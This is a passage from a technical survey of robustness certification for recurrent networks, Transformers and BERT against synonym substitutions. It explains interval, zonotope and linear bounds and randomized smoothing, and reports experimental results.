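$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1$$

The decay $a_t$ and the injection $u_t$ depend on the words but not on the state. The channels don't mix, so there is no rotation. If $a_t$, $u_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ can each take any value in an interval independently, then $h_t$ can take every value in the interval given by the product and sum rules. By induction, the interval is also exact at every later step.

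The condition about coefficients matters, because one word determines both $a_t$ and $u_t$. In minGRU, they share a gate $z_t$:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,g_t$$

Suppose the state starts at 1, the candidate $g_t$ is always 1, and the gate can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The state then stays at 1 whatever the gate's value. But the verifier bounds the decay between 0.6 and 0.8 and the injection between 0.2 and 0.4, without using the fact that they add up to 1. Its interval for the state goes from $[1, 1]$ to $[0.8, 1.2]$, then to $[0.68, 1.36]$, and converges to $[0.5, 2]$. This error is large for a state that never changes, but it stays bounded however long the text is.

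The trained models behave similarly. Xie and Alanwar trained ten networks with such channels on IMDb without certified training. The networks' median looseness ranged from about 500 to 180,000, and it changed only by factors between 0.69 and 1.06 when the text in front of the review grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. No theorem predicts so little change for two-layer networks like these. Exactness in time was not enough to make the networks certifiable against synonym substitution, since none of the ordinarily trained ones could be certified on any of 1,000 reviews.

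### Why LSTMs are different

An LSTM mixes the coordinates of its state at every word, because each gate and candidate reads the whole hidden vector through a recurrent matrix. Xie and Alanwar used this mixing to construct the two-unit LSTM mentioned earlier, whose boxes stay wide although its states converge. Its input and output gates are fixed at $\gamma = \sigma(8) \approx 0.9997$ and its forget gate at $1 - \gamma$, so almost nothing survives in the cell vector from one step to the next. The candidate is

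$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + b\,x_t)$$

with the same $U$ and $b$ as in the linear example.

The hyperbolic tangent never magnifies a difference, so the real states contract as before. For inputs of radius $e$, the box for $h$ has the same radius $\nu$ in both coordinates, and in the limit it satisfies

$$\nu = \gamma \tanh\!\big(\tanh(1.2\,\nu + 0.5\,e)\big)$$

While $\nu$ is small, both hyperbolic tangents are nearly linear and the box grows by a factor of almost 1.2 per step. They flatten out for larger $\nu$, which stops the growth at about $\nu = 0.472$. The box is then 0.943 wide, nearly half the maximum range of 2 for a hidden value in any LSTM. The limit is at least this wide for every positive input radius, and the box stays a single point only if the radius is zero.

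Smaller changes to the input therefore only delay the failure. The box reaches half its final width after 14 steps if $e = 10^{-2}$, 39 if $e = 10^{-4}$, and 90 if $e = 10^{-8}$. Making the changes a hundred times smaller delays the failure by about 25 steps. In a run of 400 steps with $e = 10^{-8}$, the box was 0.943 wide, while the hidden values of 2,000 random input sequences differed by less than $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

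The gates are constant in this construction. A gate that reads the state can cause the same trouble even with one coordinate, where nothing can rotate. Xie and Alanwar give the example

$$h_t = \sigma(3 + \ln 9 - 3h_{t-1})\,h_{t-1} + u_t$$

With $u_t = 0.1$, the state can stay at $h = 1$, where the gate is 0.9. If the state is 0.01 too high, the gate carries forward 90% of the excess, or 0.009. The gate also closes slightly, which removes 0.0027 and leaves an excess of 0.0063. Interval arithmetic treats the gate and the state as independent, so it adds the two effects and gets 0.0117. The real deviation therefore shrinks by 37% per step, while a narrow interval widens by 17%. This looseness arises within a single step, and a verifier that computed the exact range of the whole expression would avoid it. It still compounds over the text because each step starts from the wider interval left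 by the previous one.

### Boxes in trained LSTMs and GRUs

To find out whether ordinary training produces such networks, Xie and Alanwar trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on IMDb without certified training. Each network had two layers of width 64, and they cut the reviews to 512 words. On 1,000 reviews, one LSTM had 89.4% clean accuracy and one GRU had 90.7%.

For each word of 200 reviews per network, they computed how much a very small change in the state actually grows or shrinks, and how much a very small box grows or shrinks under the interval rules. The table gives the median growth factors per word. In a separate test, they gave one early word a box of radius $10^{-10}$. The last column shows how many words later the hidden vector's box reached half its maximum width.

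| Network and layer | Real change | Box | Words until half the maximum width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, first layer | 0.990 to 0.997 | 1.67 to 1.79 | 39 to 44 |
| LSTM, second layer | 0.975 to 0.991 | 1.51 to 1.60 | 33 to 36 |
| GRU, first layer | 0.83 to 0.89 | 2.17 to 2.31 | 26 to 29 |
| GRU, second layer | 0.989 to 0.993 | 1.17 to 1.19 | 25 to 27 |

Real changes fade and boxes grow in every layer. The GRU's second layer widens its own boxes only slowly, but they fill up as fast as the first layer's because it receives the first layer's wide boxes as input. These trends hold for the medians, but there are some exceptions. In the first layer of one LSTM, real changes grew slightly on about a quarter of the reviews.

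Growth this fast makes even rounding errors a problem. Outward rounding replaces every computed number with a tiny interval, and these networks magnify the intervals from more than a thousand unchanged words until the bounds are useless. Xie and Alanwar report that certificates for a single changed word on these networks don't hold under outward rounding. Most of the synonym certificates that did hold were for networks with separate channels.

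They also measured how far from the end of the text a changed word can be before the proof fails. They let one word's vector move by up to a given amount in each coordinate, kept all other words fixed, and found the certified radius, which is the largest amount at which the network's answer was still provable. With boxes, the radius fell to about a ten-thousandth or less of its value for the last word within 16 words of the end. At distances of 128 words or more, boxes certified no radius, although a word's real influence usually fades with distance.

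Zonotopes worked over longer distances but took more time to compute, and both the distance and the time grew with the number of noise terms kept. With 2,048 terms, most reviews kept at least a tenth of the last word's certified radius up to 128 words before it for the GRUs and 512 for the LSTMs. At 1,024 words, no GRU review kept that much, while 14% to 58.5% of LSTM reviews did, depending on the training run. Bounds with 2,048 terms took 19 to 47 times as long to compute as box bounds. On one network of each kind, increasing the number of terms from 256 to 16,384 raised the distance at which most reviews kept a tenth of the radius from at most 16 words to at least 1,024, the largest distance tested. Bounds with 16,384 terms took five to seven times as long as those with 2,048.

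CROWN's linear bounds kept a tenth of the radius at 64 words on all 20 reviews tested for each network. One bound at that distance took nearly three minutes, and the time grew roughly with the square of the distance. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, takes the ranges inside the network from boxes, and it failed just as boxes do. The boxes inside the network therefore cause the failure, and using linear bounds only in the last stage of the proof doesn't fix it.

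These tests move one word's vector slightly, which is much easier to certify than synonym substitution at every position. Even so, boxes certified none of 1,000 reviews for either the LSTM or the GRU. CROWN processed 30 reviews of at most 64 words for each network and also certified none. It remains open whether any kind of set with a fixed size can bound such networks over texts of arbitrary length.

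### Why certified training changes the result

These failures seem to contradict the results of Jia and colleagues and of ARC, whose proofs covered more than 90% of the IMDb reviews on which their certified-trained LSTMs were robust. Neither result would have been possible if the boxes in those networks had filled up after 40 words.

The likely explanation is that certified training lowers the box's growth factor. With a factor of 0.9, as in the earlier constant forget gate example, the total width never exceeds ten times what one word adds. With 1.7, a typical value for the first layers of the ordinary LSTMs, it passes 58,000 times that amount after 20 words. The certified loss includes the box after the last word, so an LSTM whose boxes grow this fast has a very high loss on every long review, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues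 report growth factors, so this explanation is inferred from how little their proofs lose. Xie and Alanwar's measurements on four other recurrent networks, including Mamba and minGRU, support it. On reviews with up to 4,096 words of added text, they found a looseness between 1.65 and 2.01 after certified training, compared with 500 or more after ordinary training.

Reducing the growth factor can also weaken the network's memory. The interval rules never underestimate how much a change in the state can affect later steps, so if small boxes shrink quickly in every direction, information in the state fades at least as quickly. An LSTM could avoid this with the units it could reserve for the memory test of Jia and colleagues. If those units stay separate from the rest, they behave much like Mamba's channels, which boxes can track across steps without losing precision.

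Xie and Alanwar tried certified training on three LSTMs and three GRUs, but all six gave every review the same label, so their clean and certified accuracy were both 47.4%. They then tried a version that starts from a trained network and bounds an endlessly repeated context. The LSTMs and two of the GRUs again gave every review the same label. The third GRU kept 89.4% clean accuracy but had no certificates.

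This is weak evidence against certified training for LSTMs, because the recipe also worked poorly for other networks. The Mamba models trained with it averaged only 61.7% clean accuracy. Mamba and minGRU both did much better in a second study, which used a schedule closer to that of Jia and colleagues but did not include LSTMs or GRUs. Differences in design could also matter. Jia and colleagues average the hidden vectors of all positions, so narrow early boxes still affect the result, whereas these networks classify from the last position after two recurrent layers. The failed runs suggest that success depends on the training schedule, as do the runs of Jia and colleagues without a gradual start.

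### Slow channels and contexts of any length

Training on finite texts can lower the certified loss by slowing channels down instead of making them robust, a problem that appears only on longer texts. In Mamba and minGRU, a channel's input at each word is scaled by roughly $1 - a_t$, the share of its old content that it forgets. A channel with $a_t = 0.9999$ therefore both forgets and fills very slowly. Over a 512-word review, its box reaches only about 5% of the width it would reach over an endless text, because $1 - 0.9999^{512} \approx 0.05$.

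This largely happened in Xie and Alanwar's first study. They put neutral text in front of each review, allowed synonym swaps everywhere, and averaged certified accuracy over three training runs.

| Network | Review alone | After 1,024 words | After 4,096 words | Endless repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 39.0% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| minGRU | 52.3% | 37.0% | 22.7% | 1.5% |
| Model whose input isn't scaled by $1 - a_t$ | 42.5% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 39.8% |

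Some certificates disappeared because the added text changed the network's answer, and others because the boxes became too wide. For the second group, recomputing the bounds as if every channel slower than 512 words had been filling for only 1,024 words restored 92% of the lost Mamba certificates and 71% of the minGRU ones. The exact accuracies deserve less weight, since one of the Mamba runs barely beat chance. In the second study, Mamba kept an average of 78.5% of its certificates on endless text with the new schedule alone, so the old schedule had caused part of the collapse.

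The remedy is to train on bounds that hold for text of any length, which these networks make possible. When the same passage repeats, with different swaps allowed in each copy, each channel's box converges, as the interval in the minGRU example converged to $[0.5, 2]$. A formula gives the limit without processing each copy. A somewhat larger box covers every number of copies, including none. With that box in the training loss and a cap on how slowly channels may forget, minGRU reached 83.7% clean accuracy and certified 72.2% of reviews for every number of copies, 2.8 points less than for the review alone. Mamba also kept nearly all its certificates, but two of its three runs fell below 78% clean accuracy.

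Each of these certificates covers only one repeated passage. A version for arbitrary contexts worked only when the context repeated a single word, and it certified nothing when eight different words were allowed. The limit on forgetting also has a drawback, because 4,096 neutral words after a review left no detectable trace of the review in these networks.

A box that contains its own successors, like the limit $[0.5, 2]$, is an invariant. Once the state is inside, it stays inside, so one check covers every later word. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants to replace a recurrent network with a simpler non-recurrent problem, avoiding a copy of the network for every step. It reports speedups of orders of magnitude over earlier methods. The method applies to plain recurrent networks with ReLU and to a number of steps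 fixed in advance. An LSTM always has an invariant box because its gates keep the state bounded, but the search found none that could prove anything for the ordinarily trained LSTMs of Xie and Alanwar. The GRUs' boxes were finite but allowed the correct class to trail by about 15, even with no words changed.

Another approach bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute such a bound for plain recurrent networks by copying the network once per step and solving a convex optimisation problem. They tested it on networks that predict water levels in connected tanks. On short sequences, the bound was about 1% above the largest factor they could find by searching, and on longer ones it was about 30% above.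 This gap grows far more slowly than it does with boxes in ordinary LSTMs, but they had trained these networks to be stable, and the method doesn't cover LSTM gates. The bound also combines the changes to all the words into one total distance. If each of 200 words can move by a distance $d$, the total can reach $\sqrt{200}\,d \approx 14d$, so the bound must also cover moving a single word by the full $14d$, much farther than any of its synonyms.

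## Why are attention models harder to bound?

Attention models are harder to bound because they multiply and divide quantities that all vary when a word changes, and because they connect every position in a text to every other. Their bounds are harder to derive than an LSTM's and usually take more computation. In the closest like-for-like test, however, an attention model and an LSTM were about equally certifiable against synonym swaps after certified training. Without such training, linear bounds certified far more for the attention model than for the LSTM. Depth is a greater problem than attention, since the bounds loosen quickly with each added layer.

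### What an attention layer depends on

A Transformer, the usual attention model, passes the vectors of all positions through a stack of layers. In a self-attention layer, each position $i$ turns its input $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value by multiplying it with three trained matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The layer then compares each query with every key and averages the values:

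$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel and then applies a small feed-forward network at every position.

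| | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| A new vector depends on | The previous state and one word | Every position it attends to |
| Varying quantities that are multiplied | Gates with candidates and cell values | Queries with keys, weights with values |
| Work for 200 words | 200 steps | 40,000 scores per head and layer |
| Error can compound over | Words | Layers |

The last row can favour either kind of network. A three-layer Transformer has three attention layers however long the text is, while an LSTM's bounds for a 200-word review pass through 200 steps. But each attention layer contains a longer chain of nonlinear operations than an LSTM step and adds up errors from all positions.

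### Boxes through the softmax

Jia and colleagues derived the interval rule for the softmax in 2019. If each score $s_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the weight of position $i$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all others are as low as possible:

$$\frac{e^{l_i}}{e^{l_i} + \sum_{j\ne i} e^{u_j}} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + \sum_{j\ne i} e^{l_j}}$$

For a single weight, this is the best possible interval if the scores vary independently. The bounds become loose when the network combines several weights. Suppose there are three positions and each score lies between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.063 and 0.787. If all three values are fixed at 1, their weighted average is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. But the interval rules treat each weight separately, so they bound the average only between 0.19 and 2.36.

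A word also affects both its weight and its value. Suppose a position's word vector is a single number $x$, either 1 or −1. Its value is $x$ and its score is $-2x$, and the only other position has a score of 0. If $x = 1$, the weight is 0.119 and the position contributes 0.119 to the average. If $x = -1$, the weight is 0.881 and the contribution is −0.881. The interval rules combine the weight from one word with the value from the other, so they allow contributions up to 0.881, although the true maximum is 0.119. The same mistake widened the box in the two-word LSTM, but here it occurs for every pair of positions in every head.

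### Planes for products, and two directions of substitution

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for Transformers. They use linear relaxation, which keeps the link between weights and values approximately. POPQORN's gradient search for planes would be very slow for all the products in attention. But attention multiplies the quantities directly, without a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent inside the product, so its planes have a simple formula. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then

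$$l_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x u_y$$

Expanding $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \ge 0$ gives the lower bound on $xy$, and expanding $(x-l_x)(u_y-y) \ge 0$ gives the upper bound. Shi and colleagues prove that no other bounding plane leaves less volume between itself and the surface.

To bound a whole attention layer, the verifier applies these planes to every product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate and sums the results to bound each score. It bounds the exponential of each score by a chord above and a tangent below, sums these bounds, and bounds the reciprocal of the sum in the same way. It uses the product planes again to bound each attention weight, which is an exponential times that reciprocal, and then each weight times its value. The lower bound on the sum must be positive for the reciprocal to be bounded. A tangent to $e^s$ at the point $a$ equals $e^a(l-a+1)$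 at the lower end $l$ of the score's range, so $a$ must be less than $l+1$, even if a larger $a$ would give a tighter bound.

The second obstacle is the number of connections in an attention layer. Each of the $n$ outputs depends on all $n$ positions, so backsubstitution through a network with $m$ such operations in sequence needs on the order of $m^2n^2$ coefficient matrices. Shi and colleagues therefore work forwards through attention, computing linear bounds on every value directly in terms of the changed words. When a later backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses these stored bounds to go directly to the input, which reduces the count to about $m^2n$.

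On small models trained on Yelp business reviews, with one word's vector allowed to move, computing the bounds backwards throughout took 140 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.947 in the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary distance). The combined method took 26 seconds and certified 0.946. Computing them forwards throughout took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599. The time saved by the combined method depends on few words changing, because the forward bounds need a separate block of coefficients for each changed word. Allowing synonym substitutions at every position would remove much of the advantage.

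The main experiments tested Transformers with one to three layers, four heads and a width of 256 on ten sentences of at most 32 words from each dataset. For each word in turn, Shi and colleagues computed how far its vector could move without changing the answer. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the answer, whose distance is an upper limit on the safe radius. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ radii.

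| Data | Layers | Certified by boxes | Certified by linear bounds | Distance to nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

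Each extra Transformer layer shrinks the radius that boxes certify by a factor of about 300 to 1,400. In the first layers of Xie and Alanwar's ordinary LSTMs, boxes grew by a factor of about 1.7 per word while they were small. At that rate, going from one Transformer layer to three loses about as much precision as adding 24 words to an LSTM's input. This comparison is only rough because the networks differ so much.

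Linear bounds loosen much less per layer, but they also weaken with depth. On Yelp, the certified radius falls from 48% of the upper limit to 7% as layers are added. Some of that gap may be real fragility, since a vector between two words can change the model's answer even when neither word does. But the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer barely varies with depth, which suggests that most of the decline comes from the bounds.

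Shi and colleagues also simplified the networks by removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, because the division loosened the bounds. Accuracy stayed about the same. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT because these were too hard to verify tightly. Certificates for models of that size usually rely on random sampling.

### Zonotopes and tighter softmax bounds

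A zonotope can also keep the link between a weight and its value. In the example with $x$ between −1 and 1, write $x = \epsilon_1$. The weight is then

$$p = 0.5 - 0.381\,\epsilon_1 + 0.041\,\epsilon_2$$

where $\epsilon_2$ covers the error of replacing the softmax with a line. Multiplying by $x$ gives $0.5\,\epsilon_1 - 0.381\,\epsilon_1^2 + 0.041\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$. Since $\epsilon_1^2$ can't be negative, the negative link between weight and value survives. If we replace $\epsilon_1^2$ with its midpoint and a new noise term, the contribution can reach at most 0.541, compared with 0.881 for boxes. The true maximum over the whole interval is 0.139, so a good deal of looseness remains.

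Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues built a Transformer verifier on this idea in 2021, called DeepT. It uses multi-norm zonotopes, in which a group of noise terms can share one limit on their combined size instead of each varying separately. This suits perturbations that limit the total distance a word vector may move. DeepT also rewrites the softmax as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{s_j - s_i}}$$

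This form needs no multiplication after the reciprocal, and an equal shift in all scores cancels out. DeepT also enforces the constraint that the weights add up to 1, which neither the interval rules nor the method of Shi and colleagues used. In the example with three equal values, that constraint alone removes all the error.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, found that earlier linear bounds on the softmax could be looser than a constant bound. For two positions with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, if $s_2 - s_1$ lies between −2 and 2, the first weight lies between 0.119 and 0.881 and equals 0.5 at the midpoint. The earlier linear upper bound at the midpoint is 0.912, which is looser than the constant 0.881. This happens because the earlier method bounds the exponentials with one line and the reciprocal with another,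 and the second line has to allow for the error of the first.

Wei and colleagues instead build a curved bound on the whole function and replace it with a tangent plane only at the end. They start from the logarithm of the weight,

$$\log p_1 = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j - s_1}$$

which is a concave function of the scores. To recover the weight, one has to apply the exponential, and a chord lies above the exponential everywhere on the range. Applying this chord to the concave function gives another concave function, so any tangent plane to it is a valid upper bound. In the example, a tangent at the middle of the range gives 0.665 there instead of 0.912. They prove that the curved upper bound is never looser than the earlier linear one.

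The new bounds were added to a CROWN-style verifier and tested on three attention networks, using 500 MNIST images with every pixel allowed to change by up to 4/256. The best of the new bounds raised the share of images certified as robust from 74.0% to 84.0% for the smallest network, from 60.0% to 84.6% for the middle one, and from 42.0% to 70.8% for the largest.

The gains on text were much smaller. The test used a Transformer trained on SST2, with 74% clean accuracy, and allowed each coordinate of the sentence's embedding to move by up to a given amount. At 0.10, the certified share of sentences rose from 45.0% to 47.2%, and at 0.16 from 26.4% to 28.2%. At 0.02, all versions certified 68.8%. Either most of the remaining looseness in this network's bounds came from operations other than the softmax, such as the products, or the network was not robust on many of the sentences that failed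 certification.

### Choosing between two planes

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work on the products. Shi and colleagues always use planes that touch the surface along the edge $x = l_x$, but there is an equally good pair on the opposite side:

$$u_y\,x + u_x\,y - u_x u_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; l_y\,x + u_x\,y - u_x l_y$$

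The two upper planes leave the same volume above the surface, so neither is better by that measure. Which one helps a particular proof depends on the rest of the network.

The tightest upper bound is the smaller of the two planes at each point, but that is no longer a plane. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU, as $\min(A,B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two planes. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \ge \alpha t$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this gives the linear bound

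$$xy \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,A + \alpha\,B$$

The same formula can also be derived without the ReLU, by averaging the two planes as PROVER does for LSTM gates. But the ReLU form makes it easy to reuse the methods that feed-forward verifiers use to choose $\alpha$.

Their verifier, BuFFeT, has two versions. The fast one sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by comparing how far $A - B$ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. But if the ranges of $x$ and $y$ are the same ones that define the planes, as in the printed formulas, both distances always equal $(u_x - l_x)(u_y - l_y)$. The rule then gives no preference, and any choice must come from rounding or from computing the range some other way. The bounds are sound whichever value is chosen. The slow version avoids this problem by adjusting every $\alpha$ with gradient descent to raise the final lower bound on the correct class's lead.

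Liu and colleagues tested Transformers with 1, 2, 3 and 6 layers, eight heads and a width of 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. They trained each on SST and on Yelp and ran 140 tests per model, in which one word's vector could move within an $\ell_1$ ball. With one layer, BuFFeT certified about the same radii as the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, BuFFeT's fast version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as that method's, and its slow version up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times.

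| Network, trained on SST | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, fast | BuFFeT, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

These times are averages for finding the largest certified radius. The slow version takes 65 to 97 times as long as the earlier method on these networks, but that ratio does not grow with depth.

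The radii are limited evidence about synonyms because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a ball around a word's vector may contain few real words or none. They suggest combining BuFFeT with boxes drawn around meaningful alternatives, which is close to how Jia and colleagues treat substitution sets. Liu and colleagues also change only one word at a time in all their tests.

### Can a Transformer share prefixes as ARC does?

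ARC saves work because an LSTM's state after a prefix doesn't depend on the words that follow. The argument below about how far this carries over to attention is based on the formulas above, not on experiments.

In two-way attention, which BERT-style models use, every position attends to every other. If an attacker replaces the last word of a review, that word's key and value change, and so does the output at every position. After one layer, two texts that differ only in the last word may have no vector in common, so there is no prefix state to store.

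In causal attention, which most current language models use, position $i$ attends only to itself and earlier positions. Texts that begin with the same words therefore have the same vectors for those words in every layer, so a verifier can store and reuse them. But it has to store the keys and values of every past word, because later positions attend to them. In a model with six layers of width 512, that is 6,144 numbers per word, or about 1.2 million after 200 words. The LSTMs in the ARC experiments had states of 200 numbers, regardless of the text's length.

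The growing state also makes the limit on swaps less effective. If each word in a ten-word text has one substitute, there are ten texts with exactly one swap. The first layer's key and value for a word depend only on that word and its position. If the verifier joins the stored vectors of these ten texts into one box, each word's entry covers both the original and its substitute. The box therefore also contains the vectors of the text in which all ten words have changed, so the limit on swaps does not tighten the bounds in this layer.

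For a single layer, there is a way around this if the final query $q$ is known in advance, for example because the text always ends with the same special token. The attention output is then a ratio of two running totals:

$$N_t = N_{t-1} + e^{s_t}\,v_t, \qquad D_t = D_{t-1} + e^{s_t}, \qquad z = N_L / D_L$$

This is a recurrence with a state of fixed size, and ARC's counting works on it. Suppose swapping any of the ten words raises its term in $N$ by 1. One swap can then raise the running total by only 1, whereas the joined entries would allow it to rise by 10. The one-layer Transformer that ARC certified also used a word-by-word form of attention. This approach fails with more layers because the second layer needs the first layer's output at every position, and each of those outputs uses a different query.

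### The same synonyms on an LSTM and a Transformer

Jia and colleagues certified an attention model against synonym substitutions before any verifier for Transformers existed. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their decomposable attention model compares the words of the two sentences with each other. After certified training, its accuracy on all 9,824 test pairs was 73.7% under attack, and its certified accuracy was 72.4%. A model that summed the word vectors of each sentence had 75.0% and 72.7%. Boxes were therefore tight enough to certify nearly all of the attention model's accuracy under attack, but after ordinary training its certified accuracy was only 1.4%.

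This was a mild test of attention, because the attacker could change only the second sentence and neither sentence attended to itself. When a word in the second sentence attends to the premise, the keys and values are fixed, so only the weights vary. The weights and values both vary only when the premise attends to the second sentence.

In the closest comparison with an LSTM, Xu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a Transformer on SST2 and certified both against the same synonym lists, with limits of one to six swaps. For linear bounds, they enforced the limit with the budget programme described earlier. The table shows certified accuracies, and the last four rows are averages over five training runs.

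| Network | Training | Bounds | Clean | 1 swap | 3 swaps | 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | Boxes | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer | Ordinary | Boxes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | Linear | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer | Ordinary | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| LSTM | Certified, six swaps | Boxes | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
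| Transformer | Certified, six swaps | Boxes | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| LSTM | Certified, six swaps | Boxes, then linear | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | Certified, six swaps | Boxes, then linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

After certified training, the two kinds of network perform about equally well. The Transformer leads by 0.4 or 0.8 points, which is less than the LSTM's standard deviation of about 1.5 points across runs. The Transformer's training was more reliable, with results varying by 0.3 points or less. When Xu and colleagues trained for one swap instead of six, the LSTM led by 1.3 to 1.7 points.

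After ordinary training, boxes fail on both networks, but linear bounds certify up to 65% for the Transformer and nothing for the LSTM, even though the Transformer's bounds are harder to derive. This is probably because the LSTM's chain of computation grows with the sentence. Its linear bounds pass through several products at every word, and the planes that bound each product depend on ranges that earlier errors have already widened. The Transformer's bounds pass through its layers only once, regardless of sentence length.

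The LSTM's zero is also partly due to the bounds used. Xu and colleagues' software works on any network by bounding elementary operations one at a time, so it presumably relaxes a gate's sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and their product separately. POPQORN fits one plane to the whole expression, and in the comparison with ARC it certified 28% for an ordinarily trained LSTM with up to three swaps. The Transformer's 44.5% is still higher, although the networks and the permitted sets of vectors differ. After ordinary training, ARC's boxes also certified more for the one-layer Transformer than for the LSTM.

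In these experiments, attention models were therefore harder to derive bounds for, but not harder to certify. SST2 sentences are short, though, and certification should get harder for an ordinary LSTM as texts get longer and for a Transformer as layers are added.

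## How are large pretrained models certified instead?

Researchers mostly certify large pretrained models such as BERT by randomized smoothing, which needs no bounds on the network's internal values. The method runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no permitted change to the text can overturn it. The guarantee is statistical, and it covers the majority vote, not the original model.

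### Why interval bounds have not served BERT

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried interval bound propagation on BERT and reported the certified accuracy as "N.A.". They explain that the intervals grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use. In small Transformers, each extra layer shrank the radius that intervals could certify by a factor of 300 or more, which fits this explanation. Standard BERT has twelve layers, so at that rate its certifiable radius would be more than $10^{27}$ times smaller than a one-layer model's.

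BERT's tokenization is another obstacle. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) points out that the interval methods of 2019 take whole-word vectors as input, while BERT splits many words into pieces. A synonym can have more pieces than the original word, which shifts the position of everything after it.

Work from 2026 has come closer, but only with small models. Liu and colleagues, for example, bounded a four-layer TinyBERT with one word changing at a time. Xie and Alanwar applied interval training on IMDb synonyms to seven kinds of network, none of them a pretrained Transformer. Commercial language models are harder still because layer-by-layer bounds need the weights, and outsiders have little access to the models' internal components. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) mention this limited access in *CluCERT*, alongside size and cost.

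### From a majority to a certificate

Smoothing avoids all of this because it uses only the model's answers. In SAFER, each word $w$ has a noise set $N(w)$ of up to 100 related words. SAFER makes an altered copy of a text $x$ by replacing every word with a member of its noise set, chosen uniformly at random. Let $g(x,c)$ be the share of all possible copies of $x$ that the model assigns to class $c$. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest share.

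Suppose an attacker replaces $w$ with a synonym $w'$. The copies now draw that word from $N(w')$ instead of $N(w)$, but the two sets have the same size and usually overlap. The smallest overlap that any permitted synonym can cause is

$$o(w) = \min_{w' \in S(w)} \frac{|N(w) \cap N(w')|}{|N(w)|}$$

If the attacker may change $\delta$ words, the worst case is to change the words with the smallest overlaps, $o_1, \dots, o_\delta$. A random copy uses shared words at all of those positions with probability $o_1 \cdots o_\delta$. The original and the attacked text produce each such copy with equal probability, so its contribution to the vote can't change. Only the remaining copies can, and no class's share can move by more than

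$$q = 1 - o_1 o_2 \cdots o_\delta$$

In the worst case, the correct class $y$ loses $q$ and its strongest rival $y'$ gains $q$. The certificate therefore requires

$$g(x,y) - g(x,y') > 2q$$

For two swaps, each with an overlap of 0.9, $q = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, so the lead must exceed $2q = 0.38$. With two classes, the correct one needs more than 69% of the vote. Ye and colleagues prove that this is the best possible bound using only the two vote shares.

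A text has too many possible copies to run them all, so SAFER estimates the shares from a random sample of $n$ copies. To allow for sampling error, it subtracts

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln C}{2n}}$$

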